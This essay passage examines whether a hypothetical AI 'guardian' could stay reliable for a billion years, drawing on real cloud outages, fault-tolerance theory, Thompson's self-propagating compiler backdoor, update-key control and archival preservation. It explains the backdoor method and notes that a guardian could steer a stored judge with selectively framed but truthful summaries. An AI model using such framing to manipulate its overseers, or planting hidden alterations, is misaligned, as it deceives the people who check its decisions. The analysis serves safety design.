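Gunawi and colleagues describe failed recovery as the common factor in outages that redundancy should have prevented, but they give no percentage for it because the study didn't use it as a category. For a spare to help, the system has to detect the failure and switch over correctly, and the spare has to work. The researchers found outages caused by a fault at each of these steps. A monitoring program had a bug that hid a memory leak, backup generators failed to start after a power cut, and primary and secondary network devices had the same memory error. In other cases, the recovery process did damage, for instance when traffic from crashed servers moved to healthy ones and overloaded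 them too.

### Why the percentages don't match

These studies collected different kinds of failure and assigned causes in different ways, so their figures for human error, 42% in 1985 and 4% in 2016, do not show that it declined.

| Study | Source of the data | Cause counted | Leading causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray, 1985 | Customers' reports to the manufacturer | The last component to fail | Administration 42%, software 25% |
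| Gray, 1990 | Customers' reports to the manufacturer | The last component to fail | Software 62%, operations 15% |
| Oppenheimer and colleagues | The services' internal records | The first component to fail | Operators at two services, networks at the third |
| Gunawi and colleagues | News stories and public reports | Every cause mentioned | Upgrades 16%, networks 15%, bugs 15% |

The descriptions of Gray's method come from Oppenheimer and colleagues. Suppose an operator enters a wrong setting, which triggers a bug and crashes a database. This is an operator error if you count the first component to fail, and a software failure if you count the last. Gunawi and colleagues would record configuration, human error and a bug, but only if the public report mentioned all three. If the company had blamed "a configuration problem", Gunawi and colleagues would have recorded only configuration.

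Upgrades, configuration and human error together make up 30% of the causes in the 2016 study. This total is a better, though still rough, comparison with Gray's administration category, which included maintenance and configuration. Automation probably reduced the number of human errors, but these figures don't show by how much.

### Three outages in 2025

These studies are old, and newer surveys haven't produced a single set of comparable figures. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), which collects availability data on web, cloud and gaming services, points out that cloud services have no standard reliability evaluation, whereas cars have public bodies that investigate their failures. In its 2025 analysis, the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, still found that power problems were the leading cause of serious data-centre outages. This doesn't conflict with the earlier studies, because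 the analysis counts failures of buildings, and a service spread over several buildings can survive a power cut in one.

Three large outages in 2025 show in more detail how redundant services fail. In each case, the company published its own account.

The October outage at Amazon Web Services began in northern Virginia with DynamoDB, a database that many other services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's system for turning names into numerical addresses. Amazon maintained DynamoDB's addresses automatically. One program, the Planner, drew up lists of working addresses, and three copies of another, the Enactor, put the lists into effect. The three copies ran in separate zones so that one could fail without harm.

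1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile, a second Enactor installed a much newer list and began deleting old ones.
3. The first Enactor finally installed its list, which was now badly out of date, over the new one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that list because it was so old. DynamoDB's main address in the region was now blank.
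5. The deletion left the records in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from installing another list, so engineers had to repair them by hand.

The system had three Enactors for redundancy, and the clash was possible only because there was more than one.

DynamoDB was back in under three hours, but the wider disruption lasted about 14. The system that manages Amazon's rented servers had lost contact with many of them while DynamoDB was down. When it tried to reconnect to them all, work piled up so fast that requests expired before it could finish them. Engineers had no established procedure for this and had to limit the incoming work and restart parts of the system. New servers then started before their network settings had arrived, which caused automatic health checks to trigger failover and wrongly take capacity out of service. Engineers eventually switched off the automatic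 failover.

**Google Cloud's June outage** began with new code in Service Control, a system that checks whether requests to Google's services are allowed. Google released the code region by region, the standard precaution, but the faulty part ran only when it met a certain kind of policy. No such policy existed yet, so the gradual release didn't expose the fault. Two weeks later, someone added a policy with some blank fields, and Google's database copied it around the world within seconds. The code couldn't handle the blank fields, and Service Control crashed in region after region.

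Every region had its own copy of Service Control, but they all had the same bug and received the same policy. Engineers found the cause within about ten minutes and disabled the faulty code everywhere within 40. But in the largest regions, so many copies restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all needed. One region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover.

Cloudflare runs a network that protects websites and speeds them up. In November, its engineers changed the permissions on a database, which caused a routine query to return duplicate rows. The query's results went into a file that helps Cloudflare recognise automated traffic, and the file more than doubled in size. An automated process sent the new file to machines across the network. The software that read it had a fixed size limit and crashed when the file exceeded that limit.

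The system produced a new file every five minutes. At first, only part of the database had the new permissions, so some of the files were good and the network kept recovering and failing again. This looked like an attack, and engineers spent time on the wrong explanation. Cloudflare's status page ran on separate infrastructure but happened to go down too, which made an attack seem more likely. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, once engineers had stopped the automated process and restored an older file.

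### From broken parts to changes and repairs

None of these three outages began with a broken machine. Because they are famous cases, they don't prove much about outages in general, but they fit the older studies. When redundancy handles most hardware faults, the remaining failures come mainly from changes to the system, from the software that controls all the copies, and from attempts to recover.

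Gray estimated that Tandem's redundant systems went more than 500 times as long between failures as conventional ones. A guardian AI would benefit from spare disks and processors, but the remaining failures don't shrink exponentially as it adds more of them.

Changes are the easiest cause of failure to quantify. Suppose a guardian makes *k* changes a year that affect every copy, and each has a probability *c* of permanently destroying the whole system. Changes then add about *kc* to the hazard rate. With 1,000 such changes a year, *c* would have to be below 1 in 100 trillion to meet the target of 1 in 100 billion per year. The number of copies matters only if a change reaches some copies before others and the problem shows up in the early ones in time.

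It is also hard to make recovery reliable by adding parts. The standard formula for replacing failed copies treats each replacement as an independent event that can only help. In Amazon's and Google's outages, thousands of recoveries happened at once and competed for the same resources, so each extra copy would have added to the load. Engineers can reduce this problem, for instance by making each copy wait a random time before retrying, but Google's Service Control didn't do this. Recovery code also gets much less testing in use than ordinary code, because it is rarely needed. In a guardian with very reliable hardware, some of it might run for the first time after a million years.

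### Would it help to remove the operators?

A supporter of the guardian could say that these are mostly human failures, such as forgetting to check the backups, mistyping settings and leaving fields blank, and that an AI running its own hardware wouldn't need human operators. Gray would have had some sympathy with this argument, since his top priority for improving Tandem's systems was to make them configure themselves with as little human involvement as possible.

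However, in several outages automated systems were doing the operator's job. Amazon's Enactors blanked out DynamoDB's address without any human instruction. A 2010 Facebook outage began when an automated system made an invalid change to a configuration file, according to slides from the IETF, a body that develops internet standards. Facebook had to shut down the whole site and restart it. Gunawi and colleagues describe an upgrade script that reinstalled machines that held live data. They conclude that automation reduces human error but shifts some errors into the automated process.

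The supporter's better reply is that Amazon's Enactors were simple programs, while an advanced AI could surely notice that a blank address for a major database makes no sense. It also wouldn't have to keep adding features for customers, so it could make very few changes and test each one on a small part of the system for a century before extending it to the rest. This would probably prevent most of the outages described above, which is a good reason to expect a guardian to do better than a commercial cloud.

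But slow testing finds only the faults that show up during the test. Google's gradual release didn't reveal the bug because the trigger didn't arise until later. If a fault's trigger occurs once in 10,000 years on average, a century of testing has only a 1% chance of revealing the fault. The guardian couldn't avoid changes altogether either. Gray found that putting off hardware maintenance may look good in the short term but is disastrous in the long term, and over a billion years every part would need replacing many times.

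Removing the operators would also remove the people who end the outages. Amazon's engineers repaired the address records by hand, and Cloudflare's engineers stopped the process that was spreading the bad file. Both teams had to bypass the automation. A guardian would need another system to make such repairs, and it would have to work while the main one was broken. If the same AI ran both systems, a misjudgement in the first could easily recur in the second.

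### What outage records can't measure

Gray's systems went about 11 years between failures, while the guardian's target corresponds to 100 billion years. These figures aren't directly comparable, because nearly all of the failures in Gray's systems were temporary and the guardian's target is for permanent failure. A 14-hour outage might be fine for a guardian, unless someone released a pathogen during it.

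Permanent failures are so rare in such samples that their rate is hard to estimate, and Tandem's 1,300 years of running time is far too little to test the guardian's target. Collecting more data would only partly help, because the causes of failure keep changing. Software's share of Tandem's failures rose from a quarter to well over half in five years, and the record of fault-tolerant computing covers only about half a century.

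The records are also weak evidence of how long a system would last by itself. Tandem's customers could call Tandem, and Amazon had engineers on duty all night. When Amazon's system for managing servers got stuck, people had to work out a fix that nobody had written down in advance.

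## Voters and reference copies

Amazon's and Cloudflare's engineers could compare a faulty record with what they expected it to contain. A guardian without operators has to use its own parts to make such comparisons, and these can also fail: a voter that picks the majority answer, a program that recomputes checksums, and a manager that decides which copies are dead and need replacing.

### The limit set by a single voter

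Suppose each of three copies works with probability *R* over some period, and a single voter works with probability *V*. If they fail independently, the whole system works with probability

V(3R² − 2R³)

The bracketed term is the chance that at least two of the three copies work. It can't exceed 1, so the system can't be more reliable than its voter. If the copies are 99% reliable and the voter is 99.9% reliable, the system fails about once in 770 tries, and the voter causes three-quarters of those failures. Even with a thousand copies, it would fail about once in 1,000 tries. A guardian whose only voter lasts a million years on average can't last longer than that on average.

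The standard remedy is to triplicate the voter as well. *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) describes dividing a computer into modules, building three copies of each, and putting a separate voter in front of every copy. Each voter receives all three outputs of the previous stage. If one voter fails, only the module behind it gets a wrong input, and the voters at the next stage outvote that module. A voter's failure therefore does no more harm than a module's, and each stage works with probability 3(*RV*)² − 2(*RV*)³, where *R* is the probability that a module works and *V* the probability that a voter works.

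In the paper's example, a computer has to run for as long as its average lifetime. Without redundancy, it has a 37% chance of doing so. Each voter is 99.9% reliable over the same period.

| Number of modules | Chance that the triplicated computer works |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31% |
| 67 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 98.8% |
| 100,000 | 74% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% |

Triplicating the whole computer as one module makes it less reliable, because each copy is more likely to fail than not. Using smaller modules improves reliability until the voters become the main source of failure. Modules are the best size when each is about as likely to fail as its voter, which makes the machine six times as large as the original. With 1,000 stages and only one voter per stage, the chance of success could not exceed 37%, so triplicating the voters raises it greatly.

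### From many lines to one action

Three voters produce three outputs, but a guardian often has to take a single action, such as closing a valve. Von Neumann treated the whole bundle of lines as the output of a multiplexed machine and didn't include a component that reads the bundle and acts on it. Such a component would limit the machine's reliability just as a single last gate does. His tiny failure probabilities therefore leave out the chance that this component fails.

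One way to handle the last step is to combine the outputs physically. In some aircraft, several actuators push on the same control surface, so the healthy ones overpower a faulty one. Similarly, each nerve fibre drives only part of a muscle, so a few misfires have little effect.

A guardian could also send several copies of an order and have the receiving equipment follow the majority. A broken voter would then spoil one action in one place, and the guardian could notice and send a repair. A failure that would otherwise end the guardian would become an ordinary equipment fault. That fault would still be serious if the equipment were a valve and nothing else held back a pathogen, so there would need to be more than one way to shut down each laboratory.

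### Machines that send conflicting messages

Triplicated voters agree only if they receive the same inputs. A copy with a failing transmitter might send a weak signal that one voter reads as 1 and another as 0. This is a Byzantine fault, in which a component behaves arbitrarily and may send different things to different parts of the system.

Suppose machine A has a report on a laboratory and sends it to machines B and C. We want two things. If B and C both work properly, they should settle on the same value. If A works properly too, any properly working receiver should settle on the value that A sent. B and C can tell each other what they received, and at most one of the three machines is faulty. The following cases show why this is impossible:

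1. A works and sends "dangerous" to both. C is faulty and tells B that A sent "safe". B must settle on "dangerous", because A works.
2. A is faulty and sends "dangerous" to B and "safe" to C. C truthfully tells B that A sent "safe". B has received exactly the same messages as in case 1, so it again settles on "dangerous".
3. A works and sends "safe" to both, but B is faulty and tells C that A sent "dangerous". C must settle on "safe". Its messages are the same as in case 2, so it settles on "safe" there too.

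In case 2, B and C both work properly and still disagree. Around 1980, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that tolerating *f* such faults without signatures takes at least 3*f* + 1 machines. If six machines could tolerate two faults, for example, then three machines could each simulate two of the six and tolerate one fault, which is impossible.

Four machines can agree on a report with one extra exchange, even if one of them is faulty. A sends its report to B, C and D, each of them passes on what it received to the other two, and each takes the majority of its three values. If A works and one receiver is faulty, the other two receivers each have at least two correct values, so the majority is correct. If A is faulty, all three receivers work, so they hold the same three values and reach the same result.

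With digital signatures, three machines are enough to tolerate one fault. A digital signature is a code that other machines can check but can't forge, so in case 1, C could no longer falsely report that A had sent "safe". If A signed two conflicting reports, B and C could show them to each other, conclude that A was faulty and follow a rule fixed in advance, such as treating the laboratory as dangerous. Signatures also let working machines agree no matter how many of the others are faulty.

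This assumes that messages arrive within a known time. If delays have no known limit, the requirement goes back to 3*f* + 1 even with signatures, because the other machines can't tell a dead machine from a slow one. Signatures also work only while the keys stay secret and the calculations needed to forge them remain too hard, and both are strong assumptions over a billion years.

Five copies can outvote two that are simply wrong, but without signatures they can tolerate only one Byzantine fault. If each copy has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty on a given day, the chance of having too many faults that day is about 1 in 100 million for simple errors and 1 in 100,000 for Byzantine faults. Adding copies still reduces the risk exponentially, so redundancy works against Byzantine faults too, but it takes more copies.

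But the machines can agree and still be wrong. If A works properly but its sensor has misread the laboratory, the protocol makes every machine accept the same wrong reading. Similarly, in Google's June 2025 outage, the database correctly copied a policy with blank fields to every region.

### What a checksum proves

Blum and Beyer (2018), in *Achieving Digital Permanence*, ask how you would know if a storage system returned a different value from the one you had stored. A checksum shows only that the data match the stored checksum, so it would not reveal the change if someone replaced both with a matching pair.

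The simple 32-bit checksums that catch random damage can't reliably detect deliberate changes, because it's easy to construct different data with the same checksum. A cryptographic hash is a longer checksum designed to make this infeasible. A typical one is 32 bytes, so the guardian could check a petabyte of data against a hash short enough to engrave on a metal plate. The plate would be much easier to protect than the data. But the check then depends on trusting whoever holds the plate or is allowed to replace it, and each lawful change to the data needs a new plate.

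The checking program can fail as well. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes a checker for calculations on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most large AI models. It uses exact arithmetic to avoid false alarms from rounding, but a fault in the checker can still cause one, as in any checksum scheme. A false alarm is harmless if the system checks again, but dangerous if an automatic repair responds by overwriting good data.

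Blum and Beyer recommend relying on a quorum, a large enough group of copies that agree, rather than on any single copy or checksum.

### Polling without a master copy

The library network LOCKSS works in this way. Each library's machine collects its own copy of a publication from the publisher, and no copy has special status. From time to time, a machine checks its copy as follows:

1. It picks a random sample of other machines that hold the same publication and sends each of them a fresh random number.
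2. Each of them computes a hash of that number together with its own copy, and sends back the result. The fresh number prevents a machine from reusing an old answer after its copy has changed.
3. The first machine does the same calculation on its own copy and compares the results.
4. If nearly all the others agree with it, it does nothing. If nearly all disagree, it fetches a replacement from one of them and checks again. If the vote is split, it alerts a person.

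The polls are deliberately slow, so an attacker who has taken over some of the machines can't quickly rewrite the rest, and split votes give people time to notice. The attacker also has to guess which machines will vote in a poll, which gets harder as the network grows. Five copies are too few for this protection, although they may be plenty against random disk failures.

LOCKSS has no master copy to corrupt, but it needs most of its copies to be correct. If the publisher supplied a faulty file, the polls will preserve the fault and replace any library's correct version with the faulty one. A guardian would also need something to replace the person who handles split votes.

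### A clean source and a corrupted compiler

Checking stored files isn't enough if the guardian builds its running programs from them. A compiler translates readable source code into the instructions a processor executes. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson explained how a compiler can hide a change to itself.

1. Someone alters the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
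2. They add a second alteration. Whenever the compiler compiles a new version of *itself*, it inserts both alterations into the result.
3. They compile this source once, install the resulting compiler and restore the original, clean source.

From then on, compiling the clean source produces a corrupted compiler. Inspecting the source of the compiler or the login program does not reveal the corruption, and every copy of the source passes its checksum. A guardian could keep its goal specification and source code intact for a billion years while its compiler kept building programs that did not do what their source specified.

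David A. Wheeler developed a check for this, called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler from a different origin. The second compiler compiles the clean source of the suspect compiler. This produces a new compiler whose instructions differ from the suspect's but which should behave as the source specifies. The new compiler then compiles the same source again. If the suspect has not been altered and the process always gives the same output for the same input, the result should match the suspect bit for bit, whereas Thompson's alteration would show up as a difference.

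Wheeler applied the method to real compilers, including the widely used GCC. The second compiler can have faults, as long as it doesn't contain the same hidden alteration. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source, but the source itself may still be flawed. The check also needs a second compiler that wasn't derived from the first, so the guardian would have to keep the two independent through every repair and upgrade.

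### Processors that miscalculate silently

A voter or checker also depends on the processor that runs it. Tandem could manage with two of each part because it designed its parts to stop when they failed, but some processors keep running and give wrong answers without warning. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) reports that tests on hundreds of thousands of Facebook's machines found hundreds of faulty processors. In one case, files were disappearing from a database, and the team traced the problem to one core, or processing unit, of one processor. The core always computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, though it correctly computed 142 for 1.1⁵². The wrong result made some files appear to have a size of zero, so the software skipped them. The machine's logs showed no errors. Retrying,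 which cured nearly all of Tandem's software faults, would have produced the same wrong result on this core.

Google found similar faults and called the affected cores "mercurial". *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) warns that most system software assumes a processor either works or stops. One of Google's cores made a consistent error when encrypting data and the matching error when decrypting it, so it could perfectly recover files it had encrypted, but any other machine that tried to decrypt them got gibberish.

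Suppose a guardian's copy encrypts its backups on such a core and tests each one by decrypting it on the same core. Every test would succeed until the core wore out, and then all the backups would be unreadable. Testing more often on the same machine wouldn't help, but a single test on a different machine would have revealed the problem.

AI training, which runs thousands of chips for months, has produced newer data. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, monitored 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance and found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs. That is about one incident per 220 years of running a single GPU, or one every eight days for 10,000 of them. Other companies' figures are similar. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) notes that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training to silent corruption, and Google estimated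 that such events could affect the training of its Gemini models every one to two weeks.

A chip known to be defective goes wrong far more often than the average chip. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) gives a median for defective processors of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. The figure for defective AI chips was slightly higher.

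Testing chips before use misses many of these faults. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and found that standard tests missed over 60% of defective devices. Lei and colleagues put the share missed at about 30%. The true figure is uncertain, but both estimates are far too high for a guardian to rely on an initial inspection. Only a quarter of the faults that Zheng and colleagues tracked appeared in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared around a year later. When they reran the work that had exposed a fault, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million runs.

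The damage can also outlast the error. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced errors while training two small language models. Errors in the part of the model that decides which earlier words to pay attention to barely affected its performance at first, but had the largest effect by the end of training. Errors elsewhere caused bigger initial disturbances that mostly faded. The errors were much denser than real ones, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in practice, but it does show that monitoring a model's overall performance is a poor way to detect such errors.

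These studies mostly support redundancy, because the defects they describe belong to individual chips, so a copy on a different chip will usually give the right answer. Zheng and colleagues compare GPUs with one another because they can't assume that any single one is reliable. Healthy machines must then produce exactly the same bits, so they fixed the random choices and the order of operations in training. This slowed training by less than 0.01%. The comparison would fail if many chips of the same model aged in the same way, so a guardian would want to compare chips of different designs and ages.

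### Who replaces the managers?

Something must also detect failed copies and replace them. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest using several independent managers for this. The managers can fail too, so a higher-level system replaces them, and so on. This forms a tree with the copies as its leaves, and its height grows very slowly over time.

The paper doesn't specify what replaces the managers at the top. Suppose nothing does, each level has five managers that last three years each on average, and any working manager can replace those on the level below. The top level then lasts about seven years. The next level stops getting replacements and lasts about another seven years, and so on down the tree. Each level adds only about seven years, so lasting a billion years would take around 150 million levels.

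A loop, in which the five managers can replace each other, works much better than a tree because it needs no managers above them. If replacement takes one day, the earlier formula for five copies gives the group an average life of 870 billion years. The regress can therefore end as far as independent breakdowns are concerned.

But a manager that can replace copies can also destroy them. Suppose each manager has a 1 in a million chance per year of developing a fault that makes it overwrite good copies with bad ones. If any manager can act alone, having five of them makes this disaster about five times as likely. If three of the five must approve every replacement and they fail independently, the yearly chance is about 1 in 10¹⁷. However, nothing can then be repaired unless at least three managers are working.

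Requiring a majority doesn't help if all five managers run the same faulty program for recognising a dead copy. Sandberg and Armstrong accept that their scheme has this kind of limit. They write that expanding the tree stops helping beyond some point, because outside events that hit every copy and risks from the architecture itself outweigh the chance of losing all the copies at random. Giving the managers different programs would reduce the problem, but the managers would still share a rule for counting votes and a specification of a healthy copy.

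### The update key

There must be a way to change that shared design, because otherwise the guardian would keep every mistake its designers made. Computers usually handle this with a secret signing key. Each machine accepts new software only if it carries a valid signature made with that key. This keeps out strangers, but it lets whoever holds the key change every copy at once.

Splitting the authority to approve updates among several key holders reduces the risk. Suppose five people or systems hold separate keys, any three can approve an update, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of becoming corrupt. If corrupt holders are replaced every year, the yearly chance that at least three are corrupt at once is about 1 in 100,000, which is a million times the guardian's target. With 15 holders and eight required signatures, the chance falls to about 1 in 1.7 trillion. The same figures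 apply to losing too many keys to approve any update, if each holder also has an independent 1% chance per year of losing its key.

The calculation again assumes that the holders act independently, but they might all answer to the same government or trust the same mistaken report that an update is safe. Adding holders doesn't reduce that risk, and neither would letting the guardian approve its own updates.

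Physical copies used to provide some protection. When the US government wanted to recall a volume of its published diplomatic records, it had to ask many librarians, any of whom could make the request public or quietly keep the book. A guardian could imitate this by keeping some old copies that no update can reach for a century.

Blum and Beyer's example recovery plan similarly uses a remote mirror to protect against disasters at one site, and a log of past changes to rebuild the data after widespread damage through malice or ignorance. A person or system still has to decide that an update was bad and order the return to an older version, and could also undo a good update. Without that decision, the guardian's repair system will treat the new version as correct and replace any copy that still has the old one.

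## Intact bits whose meaning is lost

A file can be useless even when every copy is perfect and every checksum matches. Blum and Beyer cite the religious texts that ancient Egyptians carved in stone. Hieroglyphs were obsolete by the fourth century CE, and the texts stayed unreadable until the Rosetta Stone turned up in 1799 with a translation. Their modern example is a fireproof box of family photos on Zip disks, packed in 1995 with a spare drive and the card that connected it to a computer. The disks may be fine, but a computer from 2018 has nowhere to plug in the card.

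Archivists therefore treat keeping the bits and keeping them usable as separate jobs.

### What a reader needs besides the file

The standard account of the second job is the reference model for an Open Archival Information System (OAIS). CCSDS (2012), a committee that sets data standards for space agencies, uses the term "representation information" for whatever a reader needs, beyond the bits, to recover their meaning. This can include a description of the file format, an explanation of what the contents refer to, and software for reading the file.

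Representation information is usually stored in separate files, which need representation information of their own. A draft of the current OAIS edition, CCSDS (2020), traces this chain for a table in the common CSV format, which separates values with commas. One row of such a table might consist of the bytes 53 49 46 53 44 45 48 46 49.

1. The ASCII standard, which assigns a number to each character, turns the bytes into "51.5,-0.1".
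2. The CSV specification, called RFC 4180, explains that the comma separates two values. It refers to ASCII but doesn't include it, so the archive has to keep or keep track of both documents.
3. A data dictionary explains that the values are a latitude and a longitude in degrees. The row gives a location in central London.
4. All three documents are in English. A reader who doesn't know English needs a dictionary and a grammar in a language they do know.

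The chain ends at something the intended readers already understand, such as a printed copy of the ASCII standard. But what readers understand changes over time, so an archive may have to add links to a chain that was once complete. The 2020 draft advises archives to record even what everybody currently knows, such as the meaning of a spreadsheet's columns, because rediscovering it later will probably cost more. The current edition, ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (2025), also asks archives to set objectives that make it easier to test whether people can still understand the material.

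Archives often keep a program that opens a file instead of a full description of its format. CCSDS warns against relying on such programs, because working software is harder to preserve than documents.

### The BBC Domesday discs

In November 1986, the BBC published a survey of British life to mark 900 years since the Domesday Book. Over a million people took part, according to ATSF's *The BBC Domesday Project*. Two videodiscs held the text, maps and photographs, and reading them required a special player and a modified school computer, which together cost about £4,000. By 2002, the discs had become a standard example of digital loss.

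*Domesday Redux*, an article in *Ariadne* by three of the rescuers, shows that the situation was less hopeless than this suggests. The UK's National Archives had received a complete system in 1986, and it still worked. Adrian Pearce recovered the data using another working system at the University of Brighton.

Pearce had no technical documentation. He connected the old computer to a modern one and copied the files. Some took more than 50 hours each, and the copying wore out the old machine's main circuit board. He then worked out the structure of the data from the raw bytes, using programming books of the period and his knowledge of how the original system behaved. The British and Irish map grids complicated the work because they used some of the same references for different places. The new version took 16 months.

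The rescuers took the pictures from the original videotapes. The earliest copies, which were in the loft of the project's founder, produced better images than the discs. The BBC put one disc's contents online in 2011, but ATSF reports that copyright questions were still delaying the other.

Very little of the content was lost, but the rescue depended on working machines, a skilled volunteer with no deadline, and a box of tapes in a loft. The rescuers said the rescue was not a model for routine preservation.

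### The Pioneer telemetry

The Pioneer 10 and 11 space probes, launched in 1972 and 1973, sent back readings of their temperatures, power and other conditions for decades. NASA stored the readings on magnetic tapes that it planned to destroy eventually. A project that began in the early 1990s saved the data by copying them to optical cartridges. *Pioneer 10/11 Telemetry Explanatory Almanac* (2026) counts 16,516 surviving files and lists gaps, including 17 missing days of Pioneer 10 data from 1972. According to the almanac, probably none of the original tapes would be readable today.

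Nobody could get a temperature from the files alone. *The Pioneer Anomaly*, a paper on the recovered data, explains that each reading is a number at a fixed position in a block of data. A reader has to know which instrument that position belongs to and put the number into a calibration formula, which gives meaningless results outside a certain range.

Researchers had very little documentation on the spacecraft until 2005, according to a longer review with the same main title, *The Pioneer Anomaly* (2010). They eventually obtained a 1971 manual, Pioneer 10 calibration data from a contractor, and the same data for Pioneer 11 from a private individual. These documents allowed modern software to interpret the entire surviving record, which extra copies of the cartridges could not have done.

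### Converting, emulating and starting from a simple computer

The usual remedy is to convert files to a newer format while software can still open the old one. Someone checks that the conversion has changed nothing important and repeats the process when the new format ages.

The Viking landers reached Mars in 1976. Staff at NASA's Planetary Data System and another NASA archive later retyped the readings from one of the landers' life-detection experiments by hand, working from microfilm and a scientist's computer printouts. The archive later updated the dataset to a newer standard. JAXA's *Viking EDR-2 Tape* notes that the ASCII version of Viking's earthquake records has lost two characters, "¬" and "|", so unpacking the file correctly still doesn't restore the data.

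In formal logic, "¬" means "not". If a guardian's goals were written in that notation and a faulty file converter dropped the character, a prohibition could become an instruction. Using the same converter on every copy would damage them all identically, and new checksums would match the damaged files. A guardian that converted its goal file every 20 years would do so 50 million times in a billion years. For a 99% chance that none of these conversions goes wrong, each could have at most a 1 in 5 billion chance of an uncorrected error.

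Converting the file back and comparing it with the original would catch many errors. This works only if the conversion is reversible, and CCSDS notes that some aren't.

Emulation leaves the file unchanged and runs its original software on an emulator, a program that makes a new computer behave like the old one. The CAMiLEON project demonstrated this with the Domesday discs in December 2002. The discs' software was easier to move because it was already designed for an imaginary computer that two makes of school computer could imitate.

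CAMiLEON and the National Archives disagreed about what to save. CAMiLEON wanted to reproduce the original experience, including slight faults in the pictures, while the National Archives wanted the best possible pictures. Neither side was wrong, but a guardian's designers would need to settle this kind of question in advance, or a later engineer might "clean up" an odd phrase in the goal specification that the founders chose deliberately.

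Emulators also age, because they run on computers that eventually disappear. Raymond Lorie, a researcher at IBM, proposed a way around this in the early 2000s, called the Universal Virtual Computer:

1. Designers specify an imaginary computer so simple that a short document describes it completely.
2. Whoever stores a file also writes a program for this computer that turns the file into plainly labelled data.
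3. The archive keeps the file, the program and the document.
4. A future reader builds an emulator for the one simple computer and can then run the decoding program for every file.

| Remedy | Work needed between now and the distant future | What future readers must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Repeated conversions, each in time | Use the current format |
| Emulation | New emulators as computers change | Operate and understand the old software |
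| Simple universal computer | None, if the stored items survive | Read the specification, write an emulator and understand the labels |

The simple computer looks like the best choice for a guardian that might have to rebuild itself after a long interruption. Its main weakness is that the decoding programs must be correct from the start, because there may be nothing left to check them against by the time anyone needs them.

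### Do file formats really die?

In 1995, Jeff Rothenberg of the RAND Corporation published an influential warning in *Scientific American*, "Ensuring the Longevity of Digital Documents". He imagined his grandchildren finding a disc in the attic in 2045, with a letter saying that the disc held the key to his fortune. They would need a working drive and software to interpret the bits. He thought formats could become unreadable within years, and he came to favour emulation because each conversion to a new format risks losing something.

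Rosenthal later replied that this had happened to almost no widely used format. A format becomes obsolete only when no available program can read it. Once millions of people have files in a format, software makers have good reason to keep supporting it, and open-source programs can outlast the companies that created the format. Andrew Jackson's *Formats over Time* (2012), a study of archived UK websites, found that obsolescence was rare on the web, which supported Rosenthal's claim.

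The archive cases mostly favour Rosenthal too. The Domesday discs were hard to recover because they used a rare player and an undocumented structure. In the early 2000s the rescuers saved the pictures as JPEG files, a format almost any device can still open. Even a program from the Viking archive, written in an old programming language and an IBM character code that few people use now, needs only a short conversion program from JAXA.

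Rothenberg was too pessimistic about common formats, but his warning applies better to specialised ones, and a guardian's goal file might well be in a format that nothing else uses. But the guardian would read the file constantly, so its reading software would have to keep working. This is close to the advice of Blum and Beyer, who recommend testing the whole process of retrieving data often enough to notice problems while there is time to fix them. Old backups that no update can reach would be most at risk.

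Rosenthal's evidence doesn't extend to a billion years, though. Suppose 100 popular formats have all survived for 30 years. Even if their fates were independent, this would show with 95% confidence only that the yearly risk for each was below about 1 in 1,000, a limit 100 million times the guardian's target. Throughout those decades, there were also people who knew how the formats worked.

### What "protect humanity" means

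A good format description will let a reader recover the words "protect humanity", but not necessarily what the founders meant by them. CCSDS cautions that the meaning of ordinary language can change significantly over long periods, and that technical terms can be short-lived even when experts all seem to understand them.

The founders could add definitions, such as defining humanity as all living members of the species *Homo sapiens*. But after a million years of evolution and genetic engineering, it may be unclear who belongs to that species, and some people may exist only as software. The founders would also need to define "living", using more words whose meanings can change. A printed page can end the chain of explanations needed to read a file format, but here it only adds more text to interpret.

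Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would end the chain with a stored mind, either an emulated human or an AI system. In their scheme, published by Forethought, the institution starts the mind from its original state whenever a case is unclear and asks it for a judgment. The mind already understands the founders' language and can know why they chose their words. It doesn't need a rule for every case, and nothing it learned during earlier cases can have changed it.

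This improves on a written text, but a stored mind is also a very large piece of software. It needs a suitable computer or an exact emulator, so it brings back the problem of preserving software, which CCSDS considers harder than preserving documents. A subtle emulator error could produce a mind that talks normally but judges differently. The founders could guard against this by storing several thousand test cases with the mind's original answers, though matching those answers wouldn't guarantee that it would judge new cases as the original would.

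### Teaching the judge about a changed world

Suppose the guardian restarts a judge a million years after it was saved in 2100 and asks it whether to shut down a laboratory. The judge may have to learn a new language, new biology, what kinds of people now exist, and which dangers they can already handle. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that even this necessary learning could change the judge's values or make it unclear how those values apply.

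The guardian can't tell the judge everything, so it has to write a summary. If the laboratory has made a vaccine that spreads from person to person, the guardian could truthfully write that the laboratory is about to release a self-copying agent that will infect everyone on Earth. It could also truthfully write that the laboratory is about to protect everyone from a deadly disease, including people whom no doctor can reach. A judge might well shut down the laboratory after reading the first summary and leave it alone after reading the second. Finnveden and colleagues note that a summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible unless it includes every crucial fact.

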